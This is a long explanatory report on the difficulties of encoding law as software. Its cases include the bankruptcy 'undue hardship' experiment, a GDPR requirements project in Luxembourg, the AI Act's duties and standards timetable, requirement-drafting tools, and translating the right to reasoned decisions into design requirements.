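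Escher and colleagues also object that nothing in a law marks it as determinate. Italy's electoral law, like the EU's limit on driving time, looks like arithmetic but can be read in more than one way. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applies every reading that a computer could follow to the complete data from the 2022 general election and measures the effect of the ambiguity down to individual members of parliament.

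### How the two professions approached the task

Escher and colleagues attribute many of the errors to differences in training. They derived these differences, which they call "modes of reasoning", from the recordings.

| Question | Computer scientists | Law students |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is the task? | Simple, with a median of 7 minutes of legal research | Complex, with a median of 31 minutes |
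| Where does the meaning come from? | The wording, plus web searches for single terms | Court decisions, practice guides and legislative history |
| Who will use the site? | A user much like themselves | A client with a legal history who needs advice |
| What is software? | Instructions they can inspect and change | A black box that turns logic into web pages |
| How does the code relate to the law? | It represents the law directly | It simplifies the law |
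| What could go wrong? | Bugs | Departures from legal practice |

The computer scientists' searches show the danger of taking a definition out of context. One computer scientist looked up "dependents" and found a definition from tax law, which differs from the one in bankruptcy law. Two teams copied their definition of "undue hardship" from the Americans with Disabilities Act, even though their sources mentioned employers and not debtors.

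None of the nine teams of computer scientists recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous. Two used disability law, six repeated the phrase and left users to decide whether it applied to them, and one left the exception out, so its site treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. Three teams found the Brunner test in their searches but did not use it, because they thought they should keep to the text of the statute. Repeating the phrase leaves the law unchanged, but it gives little help to someone who came to the site to find out what the phrase means.

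### From "undue hardship" to the poverty line

All six law students recognised the ambiguity. One refused to let the software resolve it and had the team's site send people with student loans to a lawyer. The other five teams produced tests stricter than the ones judges use.

The Brunner test requires a judge to decide whether the debtor could maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying. Many of the law students believed that a program needs a sharper boundary, so they used an existing one, the federal poverty line, which was about $30,000 a year for a household of four. This replaced a judgement about how a family lives with a comparison between two numbers.

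Suppose a family of four earns $33,000, spends heavily on a sick child's treatment and owes $4,000 a year on a student loan. A judge can consider the medical bills and what remains after the loan payment, but a program that compares income with the poverty line rejects the family at once. Courts have cancelled the loans of many debtors who did not live in poverty.

In the experiment, code made the law harsher mainly through this kind of substitution. It didn't require hostility towards debtors or ignorance of the law. The law students knew the legal test but thought a computer could not apply it, so they replaced it with one it could apply. Nobody on the team then checked whether the replacement gave the same results.

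Other changes were similar. One site asked users whether they would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities". Judges allow debtors somewhat more than that, including a little recreation such as watching television or keeping a pet. Three teams used only the Brunner test, partly because it was more specific than the alternative. That choice is right for most of the country but wrong in the First and Eighth Circuits. A site could have asked one more question, about where the user lived, and applied the local test.

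A numerical limit does not have to be harsh, since a team could have set it at twice the poverty line. Even the poverty line could occasionally favour a debtor, such as someone with a very low income who lives rent-free with relatives. Escher and colleagues leave open whether encoding generally makes law stricter, but they suggest it might because ambiguity lets judges be lenient in circumstances that are hard to specify in advance. If the program has no question about such a circumstance, the debtor cannot benefit from it.

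### What the outlines left out

An intermediate representation is an outline, flowchart or pseudocode (a program sketched in near-ordinary language) used as a step between the legal text and the finished code. Five of the six mixed teams used one, usually after spoken instructions had failed. In one team, the law student explained that a "yes" to the first question ended the questionnaire, but the computer scientist took this to mean that it led to the second question, so the law student drew a flowchart.

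Writing the instructions down helped, but the documents also had gaps. The most common format was a list of questions with notes on how to respond to each answer. In some lists, it was unclear whether the site should continue or stop after a "yes". Several law students gave no instructions for people with more than one kind of debt, and the flowchart ended as soon as someone reported a fraud debt. Yet the law students made no mistakes about the law when they discussed it directly.

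A plausible explanation is that lawyers, like judges, learn to work on one set of facts at a time. *Representing Law as Code*, a teaching page from Suffolk LIT Lab, a law school's technology lab, makes this point about their training. A lawyer advising a client with two debts would naturally deal with both, but may not think of that client when writing an outline for strangers.

The computer scientists also gave the documents more authority than they deserved. Some followed a written instruction even after the law student had corrected it aloud. One law student noticed that the site jumped to the wrong question. His partner pointed to the outline and replied that if there was a problem, "the problem's with the questions". The law student could not express the correction in terms of the outline, so they left the site as it was. Errors could also arise later. The computer scientist who worked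 from the flowchart removed some of its messages and connections and added others.

Testing could have revealed many of these mistakes, but in half of the mixed teams the law student took no part in it. Teams often tested while debugging, which looked like the programmer's job. One law student told his partner, "it doesn't seem like you need my help for that". In another team, the site produced an error during a test. The computer scientist tried again with slightly different answers, saw no error and said everything worked, and the law student agreed to submit it.

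The law students were giving up testing, the part of the work they were best qualified to do. A tester fills in a web form as an invented debtor and judges whether the resulting advice is correct, which requires legal knowledge but no programming. A law student who had posed as a debtor with both child support and a student loan would probably have noticed that the site never mentioned the loan.

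### The mixed team that succeeded

In the successful mixed team, each partner learned about the other's field. The law student read aloud from court decisions, including one about an unemployed woman with nerve damage from diabetes. The court had refused to cancel her student loans because it thought she could do sedentary work. The computer scientist responded with questions that led the pair to refine the design.

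The law student also tried to understand the code. At one point he wanted to abandon a design with twelve different responses because it would take too much typing. His partner explained that the program could assemble the responses from smaller pieces. He asked what the different files did, and his partner went through them. By the end he was writing his instructions as pseudocode with explicit branches. The finished site joined the advice on each kind of debt the user had, so it covered every combination.

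Another law student spent more than 20 minutes explaining the statute to his partner, using invented examples and discussing the competing hardship tests. Their site still handled multiple debts incorrectly. He had told his partner he was "doing no code" and took no part in the testing. This suggests that a lawyer who explains the law well also needs to understand how the program will use the explanation, although two teams are not much evidence.

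Close collaboration did not take noticeably longer. The successful team spent two hours and 37 minutes on the main task, slightly less than the average for mixed teams.

### Who would let the software decide cases

After finishing, the participants answered two questions about how others might use their sites. The first was whether they would put theirs on a website that gives legal advice to the public. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students said they would.

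The second question described an overloaded court where clerks without legal training would enter the details of each case and record the program's output as the official outcome. Fifteen computer scientists (79%) were willing to offer their software, but none of the law students were. One law student explained that his program handled only unambiguous cases and did not even cover the exceptions to those.

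Two computer scientists, one of them from the successful mixed team, had discussed the law at length with their partners, and both refused to let their programs decide cases. Two people are too few to prove that the discussions changed their minds, but their refusals fit the researchers' view that unfamiliarity with the law made the others overconfident.

The law students' distinction between advising and deciding is sensible, but it protects people less than it seems to. If a site wrongly advises a debtor that no court will cancel her student loan, she may never ask one to. The advice then has the same effect as a refusal, except that no judge has seen her case and she has no decision to appeal.

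### How far the results apply

Only one of the six mixed teams and one of the nine teams of computer scientists produced a correct site, which is too few to compare the two groups. One more success would have raised the mixed teams' rate from 17% to 33%. The experiment shows that adding a lawyer does not reliably prevent errors, but not that lawyers make no difference. Lawyers clearly made a difference on "undue hardship", since only the mixed teams noticed the problem.

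The participants were also students and recent graduates who were new to the task and would not work on it again. They had up to five hours, and on average they took about three to finish the warm-up and the main task. More time on the day would probably not have helped, because every team stopped early, but a longer project with independent reviewers and compulsory tests might have. Escher and colleagues think their conditions resemble legal hackathons and non-profit projects, and they caution against applying the results to companies with large budgets and long experience. They also studied only one statute, in a country where past court decisions carry great weight.

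The data are old for this field, since the sessions took place between April and December 2021, before AI coding assistants came into common use. A programmer today could probably learn about the Brunner test from an assistant, but AI models also encode the same law differently. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), eight language models encoded an exception for sorting biometric data in law enforcement. Four exempted any use by law enforcement, while the other four also required that the police had acquired the data lawfully. In another example from the study, a model turned a procedural safeguard into an extra condition and made a legal definition too strict.

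Nobody seems to have repeated the bankruptcy experiment. The closest studies measure whether different people encode the same law in the same way. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an Australian experiment in which three experienced coders separately encoded provisions of the Copyright Act. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), only about 4% of their basic terms matched exactly at first. When the coders agreed on key terms before encoding other provisions, 58% of their basic terms matched, but only 1% of their rules did, rising to 39% after the researchers removed differences in wording and format.

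*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* also reports a new test with two groups of four law students in Bangladesh. After training, the groups encoded sections under supervision and matched on 87% of their rules. When they encoded other sections without supervision, they matched on 18%, or 38% if rules with the same meaning count as matches. The supervisors may have steered both groups towards the same answers, and the two sets of sections may have differed in difficulty.

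Teams can also agree on a wrong reading, as several of the bankruptcy teams did when they concluded that a student loan could wipe out a fraud debt. Accuracy is hard to measure where only a court can settle what a provision means. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) notes that earlier researchers mostly checked encodings against an agency's own code, a calculator or other encodings. Those references may contain the same misreading.

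### A longer collaboration in Luxembourg

Researchers at the University of Luxembourg had more time and more relevant experience. In *Beyond silos*, Siclari, Lannier and colleagues (2025) describe the early stages of RegCheck, a project to build a tool that checks whether financial apps comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The team had three legal scholars, two specialists in software requirements and a researcher in legal informatics, the field that represents law in a form computers can process.

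The lawyers and engineers began by agreeing on vocabulary, since even "incomplete requirement" meant different things to them. The lawyers considered a requirement incomplete until they knew the context, such as the country where the software would run, while the engineers considered it incomplete if it lacked a detail such as an exact time limit. The team had planned to cover the whole GDPR but could not extract all the requirements by hand within a few months, so it covered only people's right to access the data that a company holds about them and their right to take data to another provider.

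The lawyers used flowcharts and tables, as the law students had, but the team then wrote each requirement as a plain sentence with a reference to its legal source. The team also marked requirements that came from good practice rather than a legal duty. In the last phase, the legal scholars revised the list with the legal informatics researcher, who understood both sides. The team found this researcher crucial. It also concluded that not everyone needs to take part in every step, but that is probably true only if someone can follow the meaning from one step to the next.

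The Luxembourg team also had to replace a standard with a number. Under the GDPR, a company must answer a request for access "without undue delay", and normally within one month. The team wrote one requirement to confirm receipt of the request and another to respond within a month. The response can be the data or the reasons for a delay or refusal.

This resembles the use of the poverty line, but here the number benefits the company. A company that could send the data in two days but waits 29 meets the requirement, although a regulator might consider the delay undue. Encoding a standard can therefore weaken a legal duty as well as tighten it. The individual loses in both examples, because the debtor misses relief that a judge might have granted and the customer waits longer for her data.

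The Luxembourg method looks better than an improvised outline, especially because a reviewer can trace each requirement to its source. But the evidence for it is the team's own account, which gives no error rate, and the team had yet to build the requirements into the software and test them. The team had also postponed the links between requirements, and most of the bankruptcy teams failed to fit the provisions together correctly. It had postponed the exceptions too, which matter for financial apps. For example, Belgium's law against money laundering excludes people's data protection rights where a bank processes their data under that law. A checker programmed with only the general right of access would report a violation when the bank lawfully refused a request.

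## How legal duties reach a development team

The Luxembourg team worked from a right that customers hold against a company. EU law also regulates the design of software. Since 2018, Article 25 of the GDPR has covered systems that handle personal data. From December 2027, Articles 9 to 15 of the EU's AI Act will cover AI systems that can seriously affect people. Both laws bind organisations rather than developers, so the organisations have to turn these duties into tasks for the people who write the program.

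### Data protection by design

Article 25 binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. It must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to put the data protection principles into effect, both when planning the processing and while carrying it out. One principle is data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. For example, BOSCO's results screen shows the electricity company whether a customer qualifies without revealing a disability.

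The appropriate measures depend on the state of the art, the cost, the context and the risks to people. The article gives one example, pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, and leaves the choice of other measures to the controller. Its second paragraph is more specific. By default, the controller may process only the data it needs for each purpose, and it may not make that data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the person concerned takes some action. A tester can check part of this by creating an account, changing no settings and seeing whether a stranger can view the profile.

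A supplier does not become a controller just by writing the program, and the GDPR's preamble only encourages suppliers to take data protection into account. An agency that buys software therefore has to pass its data protection duty on to the supplier through the contract. If the procurement officer forgets to include it, the developers may never learn of the duty, but the agency is still responsible for the breach.

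### Seven articles of the AI Act

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set requirements for high-risk AI systems. The provider, the organisation that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, must make sure the system meets them. High-risk systems include safety components of products such as machinery, and systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit assessment and decisions on public benefits. The Act probably does not cover BOSCO, because the preamble excludes programs that only execute rules written by people. The Act would cover a model that learned from past files who should receive a benefit.

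| Article | What the provider must do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Which remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias | How representative is sufficient |
| 11 | Write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date | How much detail each listed item needs |
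| 12 | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Which events are relevant |
| 13 | Give users instructions and make the output interpretable for them | How well they must be able to interpret it |
| 14 | Enable people to oversee the system, override it and stop it | Which form of oversight suits which risk |
| 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | What that level is |

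The provider applies these articles according to the system's intended purpose. The Act defines this purpose by the provider's own instructions, promotional material and technical documentation, as Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*. A marketing department could therefore bring a general text tool under all seven articles by advertising it as a way to screen job applicants. Deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, have separate duties, which for public bodies include a fundamental rights impact assessment.

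### The new timetable

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days before the first deadline and postponed these duties. For the listed uses, such as employment and education, it moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

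Systems already on the market before those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, according to Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software. Those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that starts using a benefits model in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before Articles 9 to 15 apply, although Article 25 of the GDPR would apply from the first day.

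According to the preamble of the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the dates changed partly because technical standards were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on when standards and similar support were ready. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The duties will therefore start in December 2027 even if some of the standards are still missing.

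### How standards are meant to supply the detail

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested to support a law. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. National standards bodies comment and vote on each draft in a stage called the enquiry, and a second, formal vote normally follows. After a standard is published, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and if so cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

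The citation gives the standard its legal force. According to the European Commission's request to the two organisations, the law presumes that a provider who follows a cited standard complies with Articles 9 to 15, as far as the standard covers them. A provider may ignore the standard but must then show compliance another way.

The work has run late almost from the start. The Commission's first request, made in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. A new request moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were then due to begin. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote on delayed drafts that do well in the enquiry. Comments from the enquiry would go into the next version of the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*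 (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary.

The first result is a standard on quality management, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a provider organises its work, which Article 17 of the Act regulates, so it will not specify which events a developer should log. A draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to the national bodies for enquiry in May 2026.

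### Technical committees and fundamental rights

Standards committees have long set requirements such as the thickness of a cable's insulation, where laboratory tests can measure the point at which people get hurt. Article 9 of the AI Act lets a provider leave a risk in place if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. If a benefits model wrongly sends 300 of every 10,000 claimants to an investigator, deciding whether that is acceptable is a value judgement that laboratory tests cannot settle.

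Critics doubt that a technical committee has the mandate or the membership for such a judgement. *From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 23 organisations that found uneven participation in the standards committees, particularly a problem for start-ups and small companies. People whom a system might harm are even less likely to have the time and money for years of meetings. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, concerned the transparency of the process and the range of experts in JTC 21. Skipping the formal vote strengthens this criticism, because a rights organisation that finds a fault during the enquiry may have to wait for the next version.

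But someone has to supply the detail, and without a standard each provider would decide alone what is acceptable, despite having an interest in the answer. According to the preamble of the Digital Omnibus, standards also reduce legal uncertainty and lower costs, especially for small companies. CEN and CENELEC stress that the enquiry is open to all stakeholders, and JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The standards are also voluntary, and the Commission reviews them before they take legal effect.

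Standards are less voluntary than they seem, because a small company is unlikely to pay lawyers to defend its own method when following a standard gives it a presumption of compliance. A standards committee could avoid the value judgement by requiring the provider only to record which risks remain, who accepted them and why. But the provider would then have to make that judgement, and its developers still wouldn't know whether 300 innocent people are too many to expose to investigation. Committees seem well suited to setting log formats and test methods, but that limit is better left to a legislator, or at least to a public authority whose decisions a court can review.

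### Article 12, step by step

Until a cited standard covers an article, the provider has to work from the wording of the law. Requirements extraction turns that wording into requirements that developers can implement and test. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (Singhal and Breaux, 2025) sets out a vocabulary for this, based on 332 paragraphs from US state laws on data breaches. Each statement gets a label, such as obligation, permission, prohibition or exemption, along with a record of who has to act, under which conditions, and how the statement relates to others, for instance as an exception.

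A company that sells software for ranking job applications is selling a high-risk system under the AI Act. Article 12 begins with the requirement that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The word "shall" marks an obligation. That sentence of the Act contains only one, but other paragraphs contain many, and the engineer has to separate them. For example, Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues count ten norms in Article 10(2), on data.

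The next task is to work out who owes the duty. The subject of the sentence is the system, which cannot owe a duty, but Article 16 makes the provider responsible. Storing the logs is a separate duty. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If an employer runs the ranking software on its own servers, the employer has to keep the logs, and the provider's developers only have to make that possible.

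Article 12(3) applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so the ranking software does not need the minimum log contents it lists. These include the time of each use and the identity of the people who verified the result. An engineer in a hurry could easily copy the list into the specification because it is the most concrete part of the article.

The engineer then has to follow the cross-references. Under Article 12(2), the log must cover events relevant for identifying situations in which the system presents a risk "within the meaning of Article 79(1)", which includes risks to fundamental rights. A log of crashes and response times is therefore not enough, because it would not help anyone discover that the software treats some applicants unfairly. A reference can also lead to an exception, as with Article 14(5), which requires two people to verify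 a face recognition result but allows exemptions for some police and border uses.

Only now can the engineer write the requirement and link it to its source. In a software team it usually becomes a ticket, an entry in the program that the team uses to assign and track its work. A ticket for the ranking software might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | For every application it ranks, the system stores the time, the model version, a reference to the application and the score. It also stores every change that a recruiter makes to a score. |
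| Reason | The product ranks job applicants, a high-risk use under Annex III, point 4 |
| Source | Article 12(1) and 12(2) |
| Test | Rank 50 applications, change one score and check that the log has 51 complete entries |
| Not included | Article 12(3), which covers only remote biometric identification |
| Related ticket | Restrict access to the log and delete old entries (GDPR, Article 25) |

When the law changes, the team can use the source field to find every ticket based on the amended article. The related ticket is necessary because the log contains personal data about applicants, so the system has to record enough to reveal unfair treatment but no more than that purpose requires. The test can show that the log contains the listed fields, but not that they are the right ones. Choosing the right fields depends on the provider's analysis of what could go wrong.

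Automatic extraction has also struggled with conditions, exceptions and references. Singhal and Breaux used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, to translate legal paragraphs into a structured form. It got about 40% of the paragraphs completely right on the first attempt. For 62%, at least one of three attempts was right, although a user would still have to recognise which one. The model was very good at definitions but poor at exemptions, references and the relationships between rules.

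### What happened to the logging ticket

Outside researchers seldom see what development teams do with such tickets. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, had access because Jarvers was the AI governance officer of the start-up they studied. The start-up makes software that supports training and work in industrial settings and has about ten people in development and related roles. Its products are not high-risk, but its managers wanted to prepare. The company already held a certificate for an international standard on AI management, but this did not make the developers aware of what each product must log or disclose, because the standard covers the organisation and not these product duties.

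Jarvers extracted 14 requirements, mainly from Articles 9 to 15, and worked with the company's chief technology officer to adapt them to the company. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner discussed them in a 90-minute workshop, the most time that management would pay for. In small groups, they noted what they already did for each requirement and proposed further steps. The whole group then placed the proposals on a chart of impact against effort. The researchers turned the results into tickets.

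The team welcomed logging because customers' error reports were often incomplete, and developers already wanted a better record of the system's behaviour. Two of them installed Langfuse, an open-source program that records a language model's inputs and outputs. This took about 32 working hours over two days. After a technical problem on the first day, the chief technology officer allowed only one more day, because a longer delay would have endangered a delivery to a customer.

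Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos consider the duty only partly fulfilled. They point to Article 12(3)(d), which requires certain systems to record who verified a result, while the start-up's log identifies only the customer organisation. They add that logging individuals might conflict with privacy. But this provision applies only to remote biometric identification, which the start-up does not appear to sell, so its log probably does not need to identify individuals. If someone had turned the criticism into a ticket, the developers would have started tracking individual workers to satisfy a rule that did not bind them, and Article 25 of the GDPR would have counted against that tracking.

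Other requirements needed hardly any new work. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. A two-hour check showed that the chatbot's name, icon and opening message already made this clear.

Three of the 14 requirements (technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance) fell in the chart's high-effort, low-impact corner, which the researchers call the "Money Pit". The developers thought the first two served auditors more than users or themselves. For the documentation, Jarvers interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of the system with them, which took about eight hours. The developers rated the benefit beyond compliance as negligible. They also did not know how much to write, because the Commission had not yet published the simplified form that the Act promises to small companies. Data governance puzzled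 them because they used other companies' models and trained none of their own.

Documentation can help outsiders find faults in a system, even though it may understandably seem useless to the developers who built it. Civio found BOSCO's fault in a technical specification and test results. The technical documentation required by the AI Act goes to authorities rather than the public, but it can help them find faults too.

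Risk management and logging are also harder to separate than they appear in the chart. Article 12 requires a record of events relevant to risks, and providers identify those risks through the analysis under Article 9. A team that skips the analysis will log whatever helps with debugging, which may be why the logging ticket was popular. Its logs may omit the events that matter to the people affected.

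After the workshop, two participants wrote that they now saw regulation less as an annoyance and more as a possible source of improvements. Seven of the eight still agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and money. The favourable comments deserve some caution, because the survey asked for names and the colleague who led the workshop was one of the researchers. The researchers followed the work for only eight weeks, in a company that had volunteered to prepare. The study shows that developers can find a legal duty useful when it solves a problem of their own, but it cannot show how often this happens.

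### What other developers and requirements experts report

Lai and colleagues looked at more organisations in less depth. They interviewed ten experts, five from industry and five from universities, and used their answers to design an online survey, which 15 professionals completed in early 2026. Fourteen of the 15 considered the AI Act important for their work, but only one reported that their organisation had fully implemented internal requirements and was monitoring them. Six used checklists, tables or wikis to check compliance, and none had automated collecting evidence. Seven spent less than ten hours a month on mapping and checking legal duties, and one said it was hard to find capacity for the Act under daily delivery pressure.

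The researchers found their participants through their own networks, mailing lists and social media, so people interested in the subject were more likely to answer. Even in a random sample, seven answers out of 15 would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 21% and 73%. The survey is therefore useful as a list of problems that exist in practice, but it can't support a claim such as "half of companies spend less than ten hours a month".

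Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to choose measures according to the risks. In a larger interview study, *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 AI developers, nearly all based in Europe, between June and August 2024 and asked them to rank five kinds of privacy risk by urgency. The risks included poor data management and models that reveal their training data. The developers produced 23 different rankings, about as many as would be expected if each had picked at random from the 120 possible orders.

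Part of the disagreement may have arisen because the researchers did not specify whether they meant risks to users, developers or businesses, and because the participants worked on different systems. A hospital and an online shop should rank privacy risks differently. But the developers also gave personal reasons for their rankings, such as a recent incident they remembered. Two developers choosing "appropriate" measures for the same system might well protect people against different risks.

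Most of the developers interviewed had heard of advanced techniques such as differential privacy, which adds calculated noise to data or results to hide any one person's contribution, but in practice they relied mainly on simpler methods, such as removing names and other identifying details. Fourteen of the 25 raised regulation, standards or guidelines when discussing how to improve privacy. One said they lacked "clear direction and clear advice, what is okay, what is not okay". Harmonised standards are meant to provide such advice for the AI Act. The sample consisted mostly of highly educated men. The interviews took place before any of the Act's duties applied, so they show how developers reason about an open-ended duty more than how they comply with this law.

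### A tool that drafts the requirements

A small company may have no one who can spend weeks extracting norms from a law. TERE4AI, an open-source tool, drafts requirements from a system's documentation. Its developers first had a language model extract individual norms from the AI Act. When a user submits a system, the model proposes facts about it, each with a quotation from the documentation, and the user can correct them. A script then applies fixed rules to determine the risk level. The model then writes requirements for the system and links each one to the norms it is based on.

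Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tested the tool in November 2026 on a program that ranks CVs and another that marks body structures in medical scans. They had also selected a system that scores welfare recipients for fraud risk, but dropped it because journalists, not the provider, had written its documentation. The tool generated 250 requirements for the other two systems. Five experts in AI ethics rated a random sample of 37 requirements concerning Articles 9 to 15. A majority gave each one at least four out of five for correctness and completeness.

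This result is good but narrow, because the experts compared each requirement with the norms it cited, so a norm that the tool had overlooked could not lower the score. The experts were not lawyers, and the test did not compare the tool's requirements with those written by another tool or by a person. The coefficient of agreement between the experts was slightly below zero, where one means full agreement and zero means no more than chance. Almost every score was a four or a five, which left little variation to agree on, so the low coefficient is less serious than it sounds. The ratings suggest that the sampled requirements contained no serious faults, but they cannot show which requirements were better or whether the full set covered the law.

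The experts' doubts mostly concerned norms that give the provider an option or apply only under a condition. In two cases, one expert objected that the tool had marked such a requirement as a "must", creating an obligation that the Act does not contain. The start-up had a similar difficulty with Article 12(3)(d). TERE4AI determines which articles apply to a system but, as Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge, not whether every norm in those articles applies.

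The experts also disagreed about whether the medical program was high-risk. Three thought it was, one considered it prohibited, and one could not tell. The answer determines whether Articles 9 to 15 apply, so this question comes before the others.

The last link, from the requirement to the program, was not tested. The tool reads only a system's documentation, not its code. Five of the 18 sampled requirements for the CV program named particular code files, but none of the experts opened them, so nobody checked whether those files could meet the requirements.

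## From a fundamental right to design requirements

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events, which is vague but gives a developer something to build. A fundamental right gives less guidance. Under the right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU Charter, the administration must give reasons for its decisions, but a developer cannot tell from this what a notice has to contain or what the program must store to produce it.

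Article 41 binds the EU's own institutions. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), cites a 2014 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated good administration as a general principle that member states must also respect when they implement EU law. Many countries, including Spain, have their own duty to give reasons.

### Values, norms and requirements

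Design for Values is a family of methods for translating moral and social values into design requirements. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) applies it to the four values at the basis of the EU Charter: dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity. The paper uses a hierarchy with three levels. The top level is a value. The second level consists of norms, in the narrow sense of properties that the technology should have to support the value. The third level consists of requirements for each norm that someone can implement. A requirement can concern people as well as software, for example "A caseworker answers questions about refusals by phone."

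Their example is privacy. In one setting, the people affected may take privacy to mean informed consent, confidentiality and the ability to have their data erased. Developers then implement consent as an opt-in and confidentiality as homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data that stay encrypted. These norms and features do not follow logically from the word "privacy", and the same norms may be insufficient or irrelevant in another setting. In a benefits office, for instance, consent protects privacy poorly, because a claimant who needs the money is hardly free to refuse.

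At each level, the designers therefore consult the people affected. They use surveys, interviews, prototypes and imagined scenarios, and they watch for participants who have fallen silent. The work proceeds in rounds, and the group may return to the norms if a prototype reveals a conflict.

The group can also work through the hierarchy from the bottom up, asking which norm and which value each requirement serves. A requirement may be a means to the higher goal, contribute to it, make it possible or remove an obstacle to it. If nobody can name a value that a requirement serves, the group can probably drop it. If a manager wants to cut a requirement to save money, the group can show which right the cut would weaken.

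Aizenberg and van den Hoven treat human rights as moral and social values rather than as the case law that courts have built on them. They point out that the resulting requirements can therefore go beyond what the law demands. For the same reason, the requirements could also fall short of the law. For example, a panel of claimants might accept a one-line refusal, but it cannot waive other people's right to reasons. A lawyer still has to compare the requirements with the law. The paper also leaves open who chooses the people to consult, how to tell whether they agree, and how many rounds of consultation are enough.

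The paper does not test the method. *Towards Engineering AI Software for Fairness* (Lazo, 2020), a master's thesis from the same university, tested a related one. Lazo broke fairness down into 36 norms and asked 12 participants to design an imaginary loan system using a prototype of that method. They specified an average of 3.75 requirements each. They found the prototype useful, especially for reflecting on fairness, but the experiment did not measure whether applicants would have fared better under their designs. The low number of requirements suggests that designers can leave out most of a value even with the full list of norms in front of them.

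### The right to a reasoned decision, step by step

Suppose a city pays a housing allowance to households with an income of up to €1,400 a month. A claimant earns €1,250. In May, a former employer also pays her €360 for unused holiday. The city's program adds the two amounts, treats €1,610 as her monthly income and refuses the allowance.

| Level | Content | What this step drops |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Good administration: people can understand a decision about them and challenge it | |
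| Norm | The decision states the legal ground and the facts relied on | The official's duty to think the case through |
| Requirement | For every decision, the system stores the version of the rules, each input with its source and date, and the path taken through the rules | Facts that the program never asked for |
| Requirement | The system produces a notice from this record, with the legal provision, the facts and the way to appeal | Choices of interpretation built into the rules |
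| Test | Claimants receive notices that contain one wrong input, and the tester counts how many find it | Errors that are not in the inputs |

The system has to store the version of the rules because the income limit may change before anyone hears the appeal. The path is the sequence of conditions that led to the result, here "income above limit" and then "no exception claimed". Storing the path makes it possible to give reasons in the notice, and showing the source of each figure makes the decision easier to challenge. If someone proposed storing the claimant's nationality too, they would have no good answer when asked which value this served. The useful records need a deletion date, like the log in the recruitment software.

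The test matters because two notices can both satisfy the norm but differ greatly in how useful they are. One reads "Your monthly income of €1,610 is above the limit of €1,400." The claimant knows that the figure is wrong but not why. The other lists €1,250 in wages and €360 from the former employer, and she sees at once that the program has counted a one-off payment as monthly income. If nine of 30 claimants find the error in the short notice and 24 find it in the detailed one, the designer knows which to use. A test like this could also have helped to define the Idaho settlement's promise that notices would "better explain" budget changes. The pass mark is another value judgement, however, because six of the 30 would miss the error even with the detailed notice.

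Some of what is lost in these steps is hard to recover. An official who has to write down her reasons may notice as she writes that they are weak, and change her mind. But a program produces the notice after reaching the result, so writing the reasons cannot improve the decision. "Facts relied on" also comes to mean only the fields in the database. If the form had no question about a disabled child, the notice will not mention the child, and the claimant may not realise that the child could have affected the decision.

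A system can meet every requirement in the table and still fail to protect the right. Suppose BOSCO had sent such notices to the Spanish widows who applied for the electricity discount as pensioners. A widow would have read that her type of pension does not qualify. The record would have been complete, the notice clear and every input correct, but the program would still have ignored her low income. A well-written notice might also have persuaded her not to complain.

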